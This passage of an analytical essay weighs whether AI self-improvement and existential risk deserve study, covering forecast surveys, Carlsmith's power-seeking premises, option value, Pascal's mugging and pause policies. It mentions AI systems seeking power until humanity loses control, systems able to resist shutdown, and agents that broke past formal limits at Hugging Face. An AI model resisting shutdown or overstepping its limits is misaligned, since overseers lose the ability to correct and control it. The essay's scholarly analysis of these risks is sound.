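Even experienced forecasters can report a probability misleadingly. Members of LEAP, the Institute's newer expert panel, estimated what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to AI progress in 2030. The Institute reported their 23% estimate in a way that made it look like the probability of rapid progress by then, and corrected the report after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. A panelist certain that a quarter of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would answer 25%, but could give the scenario itself almost any probability.

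Small changes in wording can also move forecasts by decades. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the forecast gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the year was 2098. Neither date is a forecast of superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a larger gap, of more than 69 years, in an earlier round of the survey.

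"Catastrophe" is also used inconsistently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is about 0.01% of humanity, so an expert could expect several such catastrophes and still think extinction very unlikely.

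### Multiplying the premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk by dividing it into premises and giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

| Premise, for the period to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% |
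| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Avoiding dangerous power-seeking is much harder than building systems that merely look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% the following year. None of the premises requires an intelligence explosion, or even superintelligence, so his figure isn't an estimate of the self-improvement scenario.

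Small errors in the probabilities of the premises can change their product a lot. The product would be about 13% if every premise were ten percentage points more likely (capped at 100%), and 1.6% if every premise were ten points less likely.

A worse mistake is to treat premises as independent when they have a common cause. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it's hard, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and if it's easy, each has a 10% chance. Every step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying those figures gives 12.5%. The true probability is 36.5%, because when one step happens, the others probably will too. Carlsmith avoided this mistake in principle by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps happening, but people find it hard to imagine that several doubtful things have happened and then revise their estimate of the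 next one enough.

A chain of conditions also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Luuk lists six conditions that would together be enough for a fast catastrophe, but multiplying their probabilities would leave out slow catastrophes.

None of these surveys or calculations estimates the probability that self-improvement will lead to superintelligence and then to an irreversible outcome. Researchers who have modeled the intelligence explosion alone put its odds at roughly even, both in their models' results and in their own estimates; Tadepalli's result, an explosion in 49% of simulations, is typical. Researchers' and forecasters' median estimates for human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe caused by AI, by any route, run from 0.38% to 10%, with many individual estimates outside that range. It is therefore reasonable to call a permanent AI catastrophe unlikely, but not to treat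 its probability as negligible. A catastrophe that depends on self-improvement must be less likely than one by any route, by an unknown amount.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Two 1974 economics papers, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed that a planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages will make too many irreversible choices. Once a government floods a canyon for a dam, it can't act on what it later learns about the canyon's value, but if it waits, it can still build the dam. Option value is the gain from keeping such a choice open until more is known.

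Suppose a project gains 10 if it is safe, but there is a 2% chance that it is dangerous, in which case going ahead permanently loses 200. Proceeding now is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 200, or 5.8. Waiting loses 1 but reveals whether the project is safe, so it goes ahead only if it is. Waiting is therefore worth 0.98 × 10 − 1, or 8.8. The table compares these results with a loss that people could repair by giving up 20, and with a delay that teaches them nothing.

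| | Permanent loss of 200 | Recoverable loss of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed now | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 4.8 | 8.4 |

It's better to proceed and deal with any problem afterwards if the loss is recoverable, but better to wait if the loss is permanent and people will learn something in the meantime. If they learn nothing, they face the same risk later and are worse off for having waited. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to study an outcome only where the study can inform a choice.

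An imperfect study can still justify waiting. Preventing the loss for certain would be worth 4 on average (2% of 200), and waiting loses 1, so waiting is worthwhile if it has more than a 25% chance of preventing the loss when the project is dangerous. To prevent the loss, researchers have to detect the danger and people have to stop because of it. If each has a 50% chance, the combined chance is 25% and waiting has no net benefit. False alarms reduce the value further, since each one gives up a gain of 10.

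El Louadi in effect denies that study could teach anything useful. He argues that nobody can design governance for a superintelligence that doesn't exist, and rates the problem's tractability as near zero. Predicting how a superintelligence would behave may be that intractable, but studying the earlier steps in the scenario is much less so, because companies could already measure how fast their algorithms improve, how long each generation takes, and whether small experiments predict large ones.

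The calculation also assumes that waiting keeps the choice open, which isn't true if a competitor goes ahead with the same dangerous project. Delay itself causes irreversible harm, because anyone who dies while waiting for a medical discovery can't benefit from it.

### Arguments from the size of the stakes

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom argues that almost nothing matters more than avoiding a permanent catastrophe. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to destroy its potential permanently and drastically. If Earth supports a billion people for another billion years and each lives for a century, there will be 10^16 future lives. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. His estimates are much higher if civilisation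 spreads into space.

His argument depends on several assumptions. Future lives must count as much as present ones, and their total value must be the sum of their individual values. Those lives must be worth living, and civilisation must survive long enough for most of them to be lived. Expected value must be the right guide even when probabilities are tiny. Someone must also know how to reduce the risk without increasing it somewhere else. Many people accept one or two of these assumptions and reject the rest.

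The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) without relying on distant generations. He argued that when extreme outcomes have few precedents, their estimated probability should fall slowly as the outcomes get worse, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing 10, a 1% chance of losing 100, a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. If each tenfold larger loss were a hundred times less likely, the total would be only about 1.1.

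Weitzman combined a fat tail with the assumption that suffering grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. A small sacrifice today that would leave people slightly better off in the worst future then has infinite expected value. He called this the dismal theorem. Another economist, William Nordhaus, replied that the theorem depends on treating the worst outcome as infinitely bad, although people accept small risks of death for modest benefits every day. Weitzman acknowledged that capping the loss makes the expected value finite, but the value then depends heavily on the chosen cap.

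Weitzman's warning about central estimates applies to self-improvement. In the worked example, the most likely loss is zero, so a planner who looked only at the most likely outcome would never study the danger. A forecast based only on a central value of r, the returns to research, has the same weakness. The infinite expected loss doesn't carry over directly, because deaths from extinction are limited to the number of people alive, unless future generations count too.

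### Tiny probabilities

Bostrom himself described the main problem with such reasoning in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic the next day. If Pascal gives this a one in a quadrillion chance of being true, the mugger can promise a thousand quadrillion days of happy life, for an expected gain of 1,000 days. Whatever probability Pascal names, a large enough promise outweighs it. Critics see the same structure in an argument that multiplies 10^16 lives by a millionth of a percentage point.

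Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021) why it is difficult to defend ignoring very small probabilities. In their example, someone with a guaranteed extra year of life can repeatedly swap their prospect for one with ten times as many years and 99.9% of the previous probability. Each swap looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them the person has about two chances in 10^22 of an unimaginably long life and will almost certainly die now. They can accept that result, refuse at some point to give up even a little probability for any improvement, however large, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas find all three positions unattractive.

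Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), accepts the gamble. He argues that people who reject it must let their choices depend on irrelevant facts, such as how well life went in a distant civilisation that their decision can't affect. Few people would hand the mugger their wallet, but Wilkinson's argument makes it less obvious that doing so is irrational.

The case for studying self-improvement doesn't depend on settling this philosophical question. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so a 2% chance of extinction means 166 million expected deaths, and the superforecasters' 0.38% means about 32 million. At the probabilities experts give, the risk to people alive today is reason enough to care. If the chance were one in ten billion, the expected deaths would be less than one, and the argument would work only by counting astronomical numbers of future people.

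A defender of the objection can reply that the probability of making a difference is what matters. Suppose 1,000 researchers together reduce a 2% risk by a tenth. On average, each of them reduces it by two in a million, which still amounts to about 16,600 present lives. A government that funds the whole programme reduces the risk by 0.2 percentage points, which is not a tiny probability. The weak point is the assumption that the researchers could reduce the risk by a tenth, for which there are no data.

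### Is the future's value really astronomical?

Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that a high level of risk weakens Bostrom's conclusion. Suppose every century is equally valuable and has the same chance of ending in extinction. If that chance is 20%, humanity can expect four centuries' worth of value, and eliminating this century's risk raises the figure to five. If the chance is 1%, eliminating this century's risk raises the expected value from 99 centuries' worth to 100. In both cases the gain is one century's worth of value, which is large but not astronomical.

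Bostrom's supporters reply that humanity may be living through a brief period of unusual danger. If the risk later fell to one in 10,000 per century, reducing this century's risk by ten percentage points would add about 1,000 centuries to humanity's expected future. But for even a 1% chance of surviving a billion years, humanity would have to keep its average risk below about one in two million per century. Superintelligence under human control or some form of lock-in might achieve that, but the astronomical value depends on this further speculation.

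Thorstad's objection is convincing against any argument that counts the whole future without defending such a fall in risk. It doesn't affect an argument based on people alive now.

### Rival speculations

If high stakes can make up for poor evidence, they can do so for any imagined disaster. Weitzman's list of nightmare scenarios included asteroids, pandemics and exotic particles called strangelets as well as "runaway computer systems". High stakes can also justify almost anything if someone considers only one possible outcome, because precautions could lead to disaster too. AI safety research might teach developers to build more powerful systems, or a ban might prevent the invention that would have saved humanity.

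Some critics think the claims are not even falsifiable. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable, "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, pointed out that even if an AI designed a deadly virus, someone would still have to assemble it in the right order under the right conditions, which is very hard.

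Many feared outcomes have enormous stakes, so choosing which to study requires evidence. Researchers can't safely test extinction, but they can test the claims behind the prediction. They could see whether progress keeps accelerating when staff and computing power stop growing, or whether agents can correctly plan each step of a harmless laboratory procedure. METR used its access to Anthropic to produce a disputed but informative estimate of one step in the argument. Self-improvement therefore deserves study more than a danger with no measurable steps, but not necessarily more than pandemics, which have killed millions.

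### Attention and present harms

El Louadi considers the focus on extinction harmful as well as wasteful. He divides AI risks into those people can already observe, such as lost jobs, bias and concentrated power, and speculative ones, such as recursive self-improvement. Money and political attention devoted to the speculative risks are unavailable for the observable ones. He adds that the focus on extinction helps leading companies present themselves as the only credible guardians and escape competition and privacy law. The public may also accept present harms as necessary to prevent an apocalypse.

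Researchers' priorities partly support him. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83% rated the spread of false information with AI's help a substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. Researchers may still want a danger studied when it isn't their main concern, but these figures weigh against giving it most of the attention.

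Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence that worry isn't a fixed quantity, but little evidence of how legislators and research funders divide their limited time and budgets.

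The two sets of concerns also overlap. Some of Field and colleagues' interviewees feared automated research mainly because it could concentrate power in one company, which El Louadi counts among the observable risks. Requiring companies to disclose how they use AI internally would help with both sets of concerns. El Louadi's point about companies' motives is still a reason to fund research that doesn't depend on their money or their permission to publish.

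### Research and restrictions

Accepting that the scenario deserves study doesn't commit anyone to slowing AI down. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 72% of researchers wanted more AI safety research. When asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower.

The worked example helps explain this split if a permanent ban is added as a third option. The ban gains and loses nothing, so it is worth 0. At a 2% risk, proceeding beats the ban by 5.8. At 10%, the median in the AI Impacts survey, proceeding is worth −11, so the ban is better. The two options are equal at a risk of about 4.8%, well inside the range of expert opinion. But studying first is the best of the three at any risk between 0.5% and 90%, so people who disagree sharply about the danger can still agree on research.

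That range depends on study revealing the truth. If study detected only half of the dangerous projects, it would be the best choice only at probabilities between 1% and about 8%. The gains and losses are also invented. Still, the case for a costly restriction depends much more on the exact probability, which nobody knows, than the case for cheap research does.

A bill from US senator Bernie Sanders and representative Greg Casar contains two restrictions that need different justifications. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, it would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligent systems able to resist being shut down. The value of a temporary halt depends on what people learn or build during it. A permanent ban would also give up the benefits of systems that later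 research might have shown to be safe. The poll in the headline measures public support for the bill, not whether it would do more good than harm.

Developing the means to slow AI development is a middle course between research and restriction. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time". The option-value argument requires that people be able to stop if research finds a danger, and such tools would improve the odds that they could. Developing them would require giving up far less than a halt would, although a government could misuse them.

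Luuk prefers to limit what AI systems may do rather than how intelligent they become. In his simulation of a digital setting with weak safeguards, a highly intelligent agent finished its search 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When some steps required authorisation, it was 2.8 times as fast. The simulation is abstract, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that a formal limit may not hold in practice. But a company can require approval for one kind of action and remove the requirement if it proves unnecessary, so a mistaken approval rule does much less harm than a mistaken ban.
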